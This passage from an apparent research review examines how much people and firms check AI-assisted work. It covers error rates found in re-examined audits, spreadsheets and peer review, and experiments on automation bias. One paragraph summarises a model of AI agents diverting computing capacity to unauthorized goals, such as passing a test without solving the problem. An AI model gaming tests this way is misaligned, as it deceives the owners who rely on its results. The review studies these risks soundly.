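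Experienced checkers face a second problem, because their corrections become training data that teaches AI to do more of the work. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse" and treats the data mainly as a threat to the checkers' jobs, but the same corrections could also train better automatic checks.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, are less pessimistic about training. Juniors have traditionally done menial work in exchange for it, and AI makes that work less valuable. But AI may also make a trained expert more valuable, which makes training more attractive. In their model, apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as they were before AI if a graduate working with AI is worth more than Euler's number, about 2.72, times what AI produces alone. A lawyer who is worth three times as much with AI's help as the AI alone would be above this threshold. If the lawyer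 were worth only twice as much, further advances in AI could end the apprenticeship. A revised version of the paper keeps the same threshold but compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

Counting junior jobs may miss part of the problem. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside. When AI takes over some routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices go to work for weaker experts and learn less, so growth can slow even if as many juniors have jobs as before. The result reverses if AI lets the best experts run many more projects. For example, an expert who goes from one project with four novices to three projects with two each trains six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first case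 better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go.

More accurate AI may make it harder for the people who remain to keep their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026), building on work by Singh and colleagues, assumes that people learn from a case only when the AI gets it wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to it. If people gain as much skill from one failure as they lose from one skipped case, and the AI fails on half of all cases, they must work through 67% of cases to keep their skill. If the AI fails on only 10%, they must work through 91%. These figures are high because of the assumption that correct answers teach nothing. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 91% figure falls to about 65%.

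### How much a rational worker checks

In practice, an employee using AI under a deadline often decides what to verify, but the models so far assume that the firm decides. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this employee as fully rational. The employee chooses how much of a task to delegate to AI and how hard to check the result. Checking takes effort and finds some of the AI's errors, and the employee then has to redo the faulty work by hand.

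In the paper's default numbers, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time, the AI gets it right 65% of the time, and a right result is worth 14 more to the worker than a wrong one. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the expected value of the result by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, but saves the effort of doing the task. If two workers are equally poor at finding AI errors, one who needs 1.39 units of effort for the task does it by hand, while one who needs 1.41 delegates it without checking and is right 65% of the time instead of 75%. Neither worker is lazy or overconfident. Their choices differ so sharply because each extra bit of delegation brings a worker the same gain or loss as the last, so the best choice is to delegate either nothing or everything.

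Small differences in the ability to find errors have a similar effect. When the task takes 1 unit of effort, a worker just below a certain level of checking ability does everything by hand, while a worker just above it delegates everything, puts three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking, and finds about 35% of the AI's errors. Accuracy falls from 75% to about 74% across that threshold, so the employer is slightly worse off. When the task takes 2 units of effort, everyone delegates, and accuracy depends heavily on checking ability. The weakest checkers don't check at all and are right 65% of the time, while a worker with much higher ability is right about 80% of the time.

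Improving an AI can temporarily make the work less accurate. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, weak checkers who find the task moderately tiring start to delegate without checking, and their accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. Once the AI is more accurate than the worker, delegating without checking raises accuracy.

Huang and colleagues assume that the worker bears the consequences of every error, which is seldom true of unchecked work. If the worker expects to bear only a tenth of the consequences, a correct result is worth 1.4 to them instead of 14, and delegating without checking is worthwhile whenever the task takes more than 0.14 units of effort. Looking for errors becomes pointless, because the effort of redoing a faulty task nearly equals what the worker gains from it. But manual work in the model is 75% accurate whatever the stakes. A person whom nobody checks might also get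 careless when working by hand, in which case the model overstates how much difference AI makes.

The sharp jumps are less robust than the general pattern. When Huang and colleagues make each additional bit of delegation more costly than the last, workers delegate part of their work and behavior changes smoothly. They also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 cases in a radiology study, though they present this as an illustration and not a test. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, and took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance.

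In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend a result of Bastani and Cachon to prove that an employer cannot affordably fix this with any payment rule based only on accuracy once AI errors are rare enough. In a simple case from their model, a worker who finds half of the AI's errors needs a reward of 5 per correct output when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. This is a more general form of the signatory's problem from the previous section.

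They propose planting errors. If 5% of tasks contain a seeded error and the worker earns a bonus of 10 for correcting one, the worker again finds half the errors, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. The AI's accuracy no longer matters. The scheme works only if workers can't tell seeded errors from real ones. It keeps people checking even when real errors are so rare that checking isn't worth the money.

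### Two models with better outcomes

Prices might restrain AI agents even if nobody checks their work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The unauthorized task raises a score that the agent's owner doesn't care about, but the agent values both the score and the firm's profit. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labor, so they hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it.

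A second force works against this one, because diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and such a loss reduces profits but leaves the agents' scores intact. If this effect is strong enough, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic numbers. Their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but adverse scenarios implied much larger losses. These answers are weak evidence of how much AI agents misbehave, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

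The restraint also requires an agent that cares about profit, and an agent writing a risk report may not. The more useful result for employers is that moving money from AI capacity into verification can work better than only adding verification. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the benefit disappears.

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models peer review at scientific journals. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of effort to write, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. As AI reduces that effort, the editor finds it harder to tell strong papers from weak ones, and more of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers. Reviewers who care about contributing to science then volunteer less time. Making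 papers easier to write increases verified knowledge at first, but past some point it stops doing so and may reduce it, even if the editor responds as well as possible.

If the editor can see quality directly, the same progress never reduces verified knowledge and can increase it. Researchers and reviewers, taken together, also gain from easier production in a version of the model where researchers pay for the review time they use. A manager with a pile of AI-assisted reports is in the editor's position. According to this model, an easily obtained early indication of which reports deserve attention could help a great deal, even if the full check gets no faster.

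### Evidence that could count against the models

Some of these predictions can be tested. If people redid a random sample of unchecked AI work and found it about as accurate as the unchecked human work it replaced, Catalini and colleagues would have no good reason to count the human work in full but the AI work at zero. They also predict that firms facing stricter liability will spend more on verification, which researchers could check by comparing similar firms under different rules.

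Huang and colleagues' model implies that workers of similar ability will fall into separate groups, some checking AI output thoroughly and others not at all. If their checking varied smoothly instead, that would count against the model's sharp jumps but not against the whole model, because an extension of it removes the jumps. It would be more damaging if poor checkers delegated work to a less accurate AI and their own accuracy didn't fall. Yin and colleagues' argument is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can hold pay fixed, vary the AI's error rate, and see whether people check less as errors get rarer.

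Evidence on volume is mixed so far. Gan reports that at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviews per paper have stayed at about four since 2021 despite rising submissions. This goes against a simple prediction that the share of work people check must fall. But since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident, so each paper may be getting less scrutiny. Reluctance to review is a poor test of Achim's model because it began long before AI could write papers. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

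Pinter's model is harder to refute because diverted work looks finished, so someone would have to verify it to find out how much there is. The predictions about future checkers will take the longest to test because, as Gan points out, a cut in junior hiring can't reduce the number of senior evaluators until the missing recruits would have become senior. If that takes ten years, a full supply of experienced checkers in 2027 wouldn't be evidence for or against the argument, and a sudden shortage would probably have another cause.

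## What re-examination of unchecked human work has found

The error rates in the examples so far were invented. Real ones are scarce because somebody has to pay to redo work that the organization didn't think worth checking. Researchers and regulators have rechecked a few kinds of work, mainly spreadsheets, scientific papers and company audits. Much of that work had already gone through some review, so reports that nobody checks at all may contain more errors.

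### How much of the work anyone uses

The World Bank spends about a quarter of its budget for country services on knowledge products, including reports that advise governments on policy. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) counted downloads and citations for 1,611 policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32%), while about 13% had at least 250 downloads. Of the 1,201 reports that Google Scholar covered, 1,054 (88%) had no citations.

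Some of the reports were too new to have found readers. Of those from 2012, 41% had no downloads, compared with 29% of those from 2008. Only about half of the reports had the stated aim of informing public debate, and others dealt with narrow technical questions or helped design loans. The download figures also come from a single database. The World Bank replied in *Of report downloads and impact* that the clients who commissioned the reports had certainly received them, and that other people often got copies by email or in print.

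There is some evidence that clients used the work. The Bank asked government clients whether 210 projects from 2012 had changed a policy, regulation or institution. It got answers for 113 projects, and 77% of those were yes. But many clients didn't reply, and if none of the projects without an answer changed anything, the share falls to about 41% of all 210. The leader of each project could also choose whom the Bank asked.

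A report with no downloads may therefore have been useful to the ministry that ordered it, but it is less likely that anyone outside the ministry noticed an error in it. Neither measure shows whether the reports were right, since a client can act on a wrong figure as easily as a correct one.

### How much of the work has faults

Spreadsheets are the best-studied work that resembles the lender's risk report. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gathers the results of 85 inspections of spreadsheets in use at organizations. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, which took several days each. At least one error turned up in 94% of the spreadsheets. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets and got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong.

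A low error rate per cell produces a high one per spreadsheet. If a share p of the formulas is wrong, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a spreadsheet with n different formulas contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

as *Correctness is not enough* (2008) sets out. With p at 3.9%, the chance is 63% for 25 formulas and 98% for 100.

The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the inspectors look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reviews seven field audits that together found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%. A low rate of human error may therefore reflect a quick inspection. The choice of spreadsheets can bias the rate in either direction. *Correctness is not enough* points out that owners may submit the spreadsheets they distrust, or the ones they value most and have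 already examined closely.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, also re-examines parts of selected company audits each year after they are finished. It lists an audit as deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that in 2025, 8% of the 256 inspected audits by the four largest firms were deficient. The rate was 34% for BDO (29 audits inspected) and 33% for Grant Thornton (27). Across the six firms, about one inspected audit in eight was deficient.

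Other inspections have found higher rates of deficient audits. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a rate of 39% across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers an international survey of the six largest global audit networks. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed to the survey, which found that the three-year average share of audits with findings rose from 30% to 33%.

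The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator, grades audits by how much improvement they needed. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 21% of 116 audits needed more than limited improvements, including three that needed significant improvements. The FRC inspected only 13 audits at firms outside the largest six, and more than half of those needed more than limited improvements.

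Regulators pick most of these audits because they look risky, which should make the rates higher than for audits in general. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) separates the audits chosen for risk from those chosen at random or through a team that looks at special topics. Together with the 2024 total from Ho and Flook, this allows a rough comparison.

| Inspection year | Chosen for risk | Deficient | Chosen otherwise | Deficient |
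|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| 2024 | 48 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 48 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| All three | 138 | 21 (15%) | 45 | 3 (7%) |

The audits chosen for risk were deficient about twice as often as the others, though three deficient audits in the other group are too few to measure the difference well. The FRC also compared high-risk and lower-risk audits at the six largest British firms and found no significant difference in quality. Choosing audits for risk probably raises the published deficiency rates somewhat, but lower-risk audits have faults too.

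The recent improvement is also in doubt. The rate at the four largest American firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, and then to 8%. Kramer (2026), in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance would produce such a large drop about once in 14,000 times. Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects the regulator has become laxer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget.

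Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY, one of the firms, credits its improvement to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. The inspection figures can't show whether audits got better, because less demanding inspectors would also report fewer faults.

Other scientists can check published research by repeating the whole study. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported a statistically significant effect. Only 36% of the repeats found a significant effect, compared with the roughly 90% expected if the original effects had been real and accurately measured. A similar project in experimental economics reproduced 61% of results, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reviews this literature.

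A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original researchers made a mistake, because the new participants may differ or the first result may have been a fluke. Rerunning the original calculations comes closer to verification as defined here. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. That figure is also hard to read as an error rate, because nobody can rerun even a correct calculation without the files.

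### How many faults the usual checks catch

A field inspection can't measure how well the original check worked. The inspector sees the faults that remain in a signed audit or a published paper, but has no record of those that colleagues and reviewers corrected earlier. A study that plants errors before the check can measure this, because the researchers know how many they planted.

Medical journals have tested peer review, in which outside experts assess a manuscript before publication. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they commented on.

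Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and reported it in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. They sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Short training courses had little effect.

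If two reviewers each independently find 29% of the errors, together they find about half, and three find about 64%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

These counts understate what reviewers could have found. A reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper was so bad that they listed three fatal flaws, stopped there, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the 607 reviewers, supports this explanation. Reviewers without training found an average of 2.13 major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting the paper.

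A check can therefore miss three-quarters of the errors and still stop most of the faulty work. That is good enough for a journal, which can reject a whole paper, but much less useful to the lender, which needs a risk report every quarter and has to know which figures to correct. A journal still can't assume that a favorable review means a sound paper. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments, the error that reviewers caught most often.

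Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but a test on real manuscripts also gave a low figure. Reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. (AI systems can do better with planted errors: the best one tested by Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, caught 71 of 100 in psychology papers, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms.)

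People do better with spreadsheets. In nine experiments that Panko summarizes, more than 1,000 participants found an average of 60% of the errors, but detection rates varied widely from error to error. In one study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest. More than 40% missed even the simplest errors.

A checker who finds 60% of errors may still leave some in nearly every complicated spreadsheet. If a spreadsheet has ten errors and the checker has a 60% chance of finding each, four remain on average, and the chance of finding all ten is less than 1%. An inspector who later counts the spreadsheets with at least one error will conclude that the check achieved almost nothing, even though it removed most of the errors.

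Omissions are especially hard to catch, according to Panko. They made up 31% of the errors in one spreadsheet-building experiment. The lender's missing subsidiary is an omission, so the 60% average is probably too optimistic for it.

### How many of the faults are material

An inspector may record a fault that would never have changed a decision. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarizes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets that separated wrong results from poor practice. For example, typing a tax rate into a formula instead of its own cell is poor practice, but the result is right until the rate changes.

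Estimates of how many spreadsheets have serious errors differ widely. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two professional spreadsheet auditors independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% contain what one called "show stopper" errors. The accounting firm KPMG found errors in 91% of 22 spreadsheets, counting only those that would make a difference to decision makers, which is close to this report's definition of a material error. A show stopper is presumably worse than that, and 22 spreadsheets are a small sample, but the true rate of material errors is still very uncertain.

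The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, gives the lowest estimate for company audits. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. An auditor who collects too little evidence may still reach the right opinion, since most accounts may have been right to begin with.

However, one in 312 is best read as a minimum. The PCAOB's inspectors look at only part of each audit. They see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's books or managers, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. Although the inspections are good evidence of how often auditors skip necessary steps, they are weak evidence of how often the accounts mislead investors.

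Studies of published papers have found errors, some of which affected the conclusions. According to *The present and future of peer review*, 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported, and inconsistent p-values affected the conclusions in one case in eight. (A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect.) *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found that journals had published corrections to 19% of 127 articles on medical trials. Six of the 38 corrected errors were major, meaning that they affected the study's conclusions. The corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

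The invented figure of 10% of human reports containing a material error is therefore not a harsh assumption, at least for complicated work such as a financial model. It may be too high for short, routine documents, which few of these studies cover. An AI system that makes a material error in one complicated report in ten could be as good as the people it replaces, or better.

### Whether errors in unread work matter

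An error in a report that nobody reads changes no decision, so it seems natural to leave such reports out of the comparison. Some critics go further and doubt that the work was worth doing. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that a large and growing number of people do jobs they themselves consider pointless. One of his categories, the "box tickers", consists of people whose work allows an organization to claim that it is doing something it isn't. A report that exists only to complete a file would be typical of their work.

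Graeber drew on a British poll in which 37% of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Soffia, Wood and Burchell tested his theory against large surveys of European employees. Only 4.8% of employees in 2015 said they rarely or never had the feeling of doing useful work, down from 7.8% in 2005. The differences between occupations also didn't fit Graeber's predictions. Employees who felt their work was useless tended to have poor managers and unpleasant workplaces, which suggests that the feeling partly depends on how employers treat people.

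The surveys asked different questions, and someone can feel useful to an employer without believing that the employer does the world any good. Soffia and colleagues have the better evidence on whether useless jobs are common and spreading. But their result is weak evidence about useless documents because it concerns whole jobs. A nurse may do obviously useful work and still spend an hour a day on forms that nobody opens. The World Bank's download counts are more relevant, though they cover one publisher and exclude copies that clients received directly.

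A document that is useless today may matter later. Lawyers read old files in a lawsuit, investigators read them after an accident, and a new employee may rely on them after taking over a job. When the energy company Enron faced legal action, its spreadsheets became evidence, and researchers later analyzed 9,120 of them that contained formulas. Panko cites that collection to show how large corporate spreadsheets are. It also shows that files people made for their own use can end up in court, though not whether an error in any of them affected the case. People may also read a document late without a lawsuit or an accident. One World Bank report was downloaded 544 times in its third year, more than in its first two years combined.

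Whether a rare later use justifies a check depends on the numbers. Suppose 10% of the lender's unread files contain a serious error, each file has a 1% chance that someone will one day rely on it, and relying on a faulty one costs $500,000. Verifying a file costs $200 and finds half of the errors. The expected saving per file is

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $250

so verification is just worthwhile. If AI writes the files and 4% are faulty, the saving drops to $100, and the lender should leave them unchecked. If the chance of later use is only 0.1%, verification isn't worthwhile for either.

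The lender can often wait to verify a file until someone needs it. If it has kept the loan ledger, an analyst can rerun the property query years later and find the missing subsidiary. Waiting doesn't work for a record of something nobody can observe again, such as a maintenance log stating that a technician tightened a bolt, or a handover note by an employee who has since died. After an accident, the log may be the only evidence investigators have of what the technician did, and they may be unable to tell if it is wrong. Someone needs to check such a log while the bolt can still be inspected, even if nobody expects to read the log.

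## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI output

In most experiments on AI output, researchers plant errors or pick cases that an AI system got wrong, then give the output to people who have to act on it, such as doctors replying to patients. Many of the experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it.

### How many errors people miss

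The experiment closest to ordinary office work is by Biro and colleagues (2025), whose results appear in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

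Peer reviewers at the *BMJ* also caught about a third of the major errors planted in human manuscripts. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and Biro and colleagues didn't give other physicians the same drafts under a colleague's name. Their experiment shows that physicians review AI drafts poorly, but it doesn't show whether they would review human drafts any better.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

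| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second set wrong. The radiologists had suggestions for every image, so the results don't show how they would have done without any. The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

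In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these without the AI, but only 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

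With the AI, the same readers did better on the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% on their own. Automation bias would predict the opposite. Because the AI round always came second, the experiment can't rule out that readers had become more reluctant by then to call women back for tests, which would explain both results. The AI also gives each mark a score out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. In one healthy case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks scored between 10% and 35%, and the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six to two.

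The AI's false alarms misled some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone and 23% when using the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. A warning may not be enough to protect people. In an experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

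### Why better AI can mean less attention

Some of this reliance may be rational. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The recruiter can follow the AI's recommendation or make an effort, at a cost of C, that always reveals the right answer. If u is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, following it is worth 1 − u and checking is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks only if

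u > C

Suppose C is 0.10 and every recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong. The recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI cuts that chance to 8%, the recruiter stops checking, and 8% of decisions are wrong. Mistakes almost disappear again only when the AI is nearly perfect. In the full model, u differs from one candidate to the next, and a more precise AI leaves fewer candidates who seem worth checking.

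The recruiter gains from the first improvement, because errors now cost 0.08 on average, less than the 0.10 that checking used to cost. An employer that bears the cost of a bad hire and pays the same salary either way is worse off. The employer's loss depends on the assumption that recruiters who try hard always get the right answer. If they still got more than 8% of decisions wrong, the better AI would make decisions more accurate.

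Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or one of three AI systems, and those with AI were told how accurate their system was. They could all earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback on each decision, and the other 32 had no feedback.

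| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | 75% | 85% | over 99% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | about 75.5% | about 74.5% | about 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | about 30 | about 19 | about 19 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The accuracy of their decisions differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant (p of about 0.05).

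The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé with the weaker AI than with the better one, though they opened about the same number of sections. This fits the prediction by Yin and colleagues that people who are paid for accuracy check less as AI errors get rarer. However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference came from extra effort with the weaker AI rather than reduced effort with the better one.

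More important for unchecked work, the table also shows that the better AI alone was right 85% of the time, about ten points more often than the recruiters who used it. An employer choosing between the two systems would therefore have made the most accurate decisions by using the better AI and accepting every recommendation. This can't happen in the model, where effort always succeeds, but recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time.

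Reviewers' beliefs about an AI's accuracy can also affect how much they check, regardless of its actual accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having AI models review short client briefs, 30% of which were faulty. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the models looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the models looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. People may respond differently, but an office that relies on a vendor's accuracy figure faces the same risk if its own documents are harder than the vendor's test cases.

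### Pay, feedback and time pressure

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the wrong, intuitive answer about half the time. People consulted it on roughly half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time.

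That 80% overstates the harm, because some of those people would have given the intuitive answer anyway. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These average about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still improved overall accuracy. If people's behavior had stayed the same, the chatbot would have helped as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

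In the second study, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy but had no reliable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% among participants without pay or feedback.

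| Puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people more accurate in both situations, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 before. Shaw and Nave varied pay and feedback together, so their results don't separate the two effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not reduce raters' over-reliance on AI judgments. Feedback may therefore have helped more than pay in the puzzle study, though the two studies used different tasks and payments. That would be a problem for unchecked work, where feedback comes late or never.

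How people are paid matters too. In an image-classification experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a dynamic payment scheme reduced over-reliance and improved results, while people gamed a static one. Pay doesn't always make people admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this suppression even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned money. Shaw and Nave's participants risked only small amounts of money, and nobody held them accountable for mistakes. The chief risk officer who signs the lender's report has more to lose, so these results may understate how carefully such a person would check.

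### When review makes accurate output worse

Reviewers can also reject output that was right. If a is the share of AI outputs that are right, f the share of right outputs that reviewers spoil, and c the share of wrong ones that they correct, then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

Reviewing AI answers improves on accepting them all only if reviewers correct more wrong answers than they replace right ones with wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. Even if they had replaced every rejected wrong answer with the right one, their judgment would have beaten blind acceptance only if the chatbot was right less than about 73% of the time. With pay and feedback, people rejected 7.8% of right answers and 42.3% of wrong ones, which raises the threshold to about 84%.

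As AI gets more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and are more likely to make sound work worse when they change it. In the invented example used earlier, 96% of AI reports are sound. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the faulty ones improves 1.6 reports in every 100, but would cancel that gain by spoiling 1.7% of the sound ones. The risk is greatest for judgments such as whom to interview, where the reviewer has only another opinion to compare with the AI's. An analyst who reruns a query and compares the result with the ledger is unlikely to replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

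Physicians also gained little from accurate AI in a randomized trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). They diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and scored 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Trials in which AI help improved results

The largest trial in Sánchez's review compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists among almost 106,000 women in Sweden. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. It found 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8%, and cleared healthy women equally often. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and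 Visual Search* found that radiologists also distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with AI in a set of 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer.

These results are compatible with the harm measured by Taib and colleagues, who chose cases so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%). A fall of 32 percentage points in the detection of those cancers lowers the overall detection rate by about 11 points. If an AI misses only 10% of cancers, the same fall lowers the overall rate by about 3 points, and better detection of the other 90% can easily make up for that. Readers may depend on the AI just as much in both settings, but it makes fewer mistakes in the second.

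Management consultants showed a similar split in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues now published in *Organization Science*. The consultants did better work with AI on tasks that suited it, but were right less often when they used it on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. Whether AI helps an office overall thus depends on how much of the office's work is beyond the AI's abilities and whether staff can tell which tasks those are.

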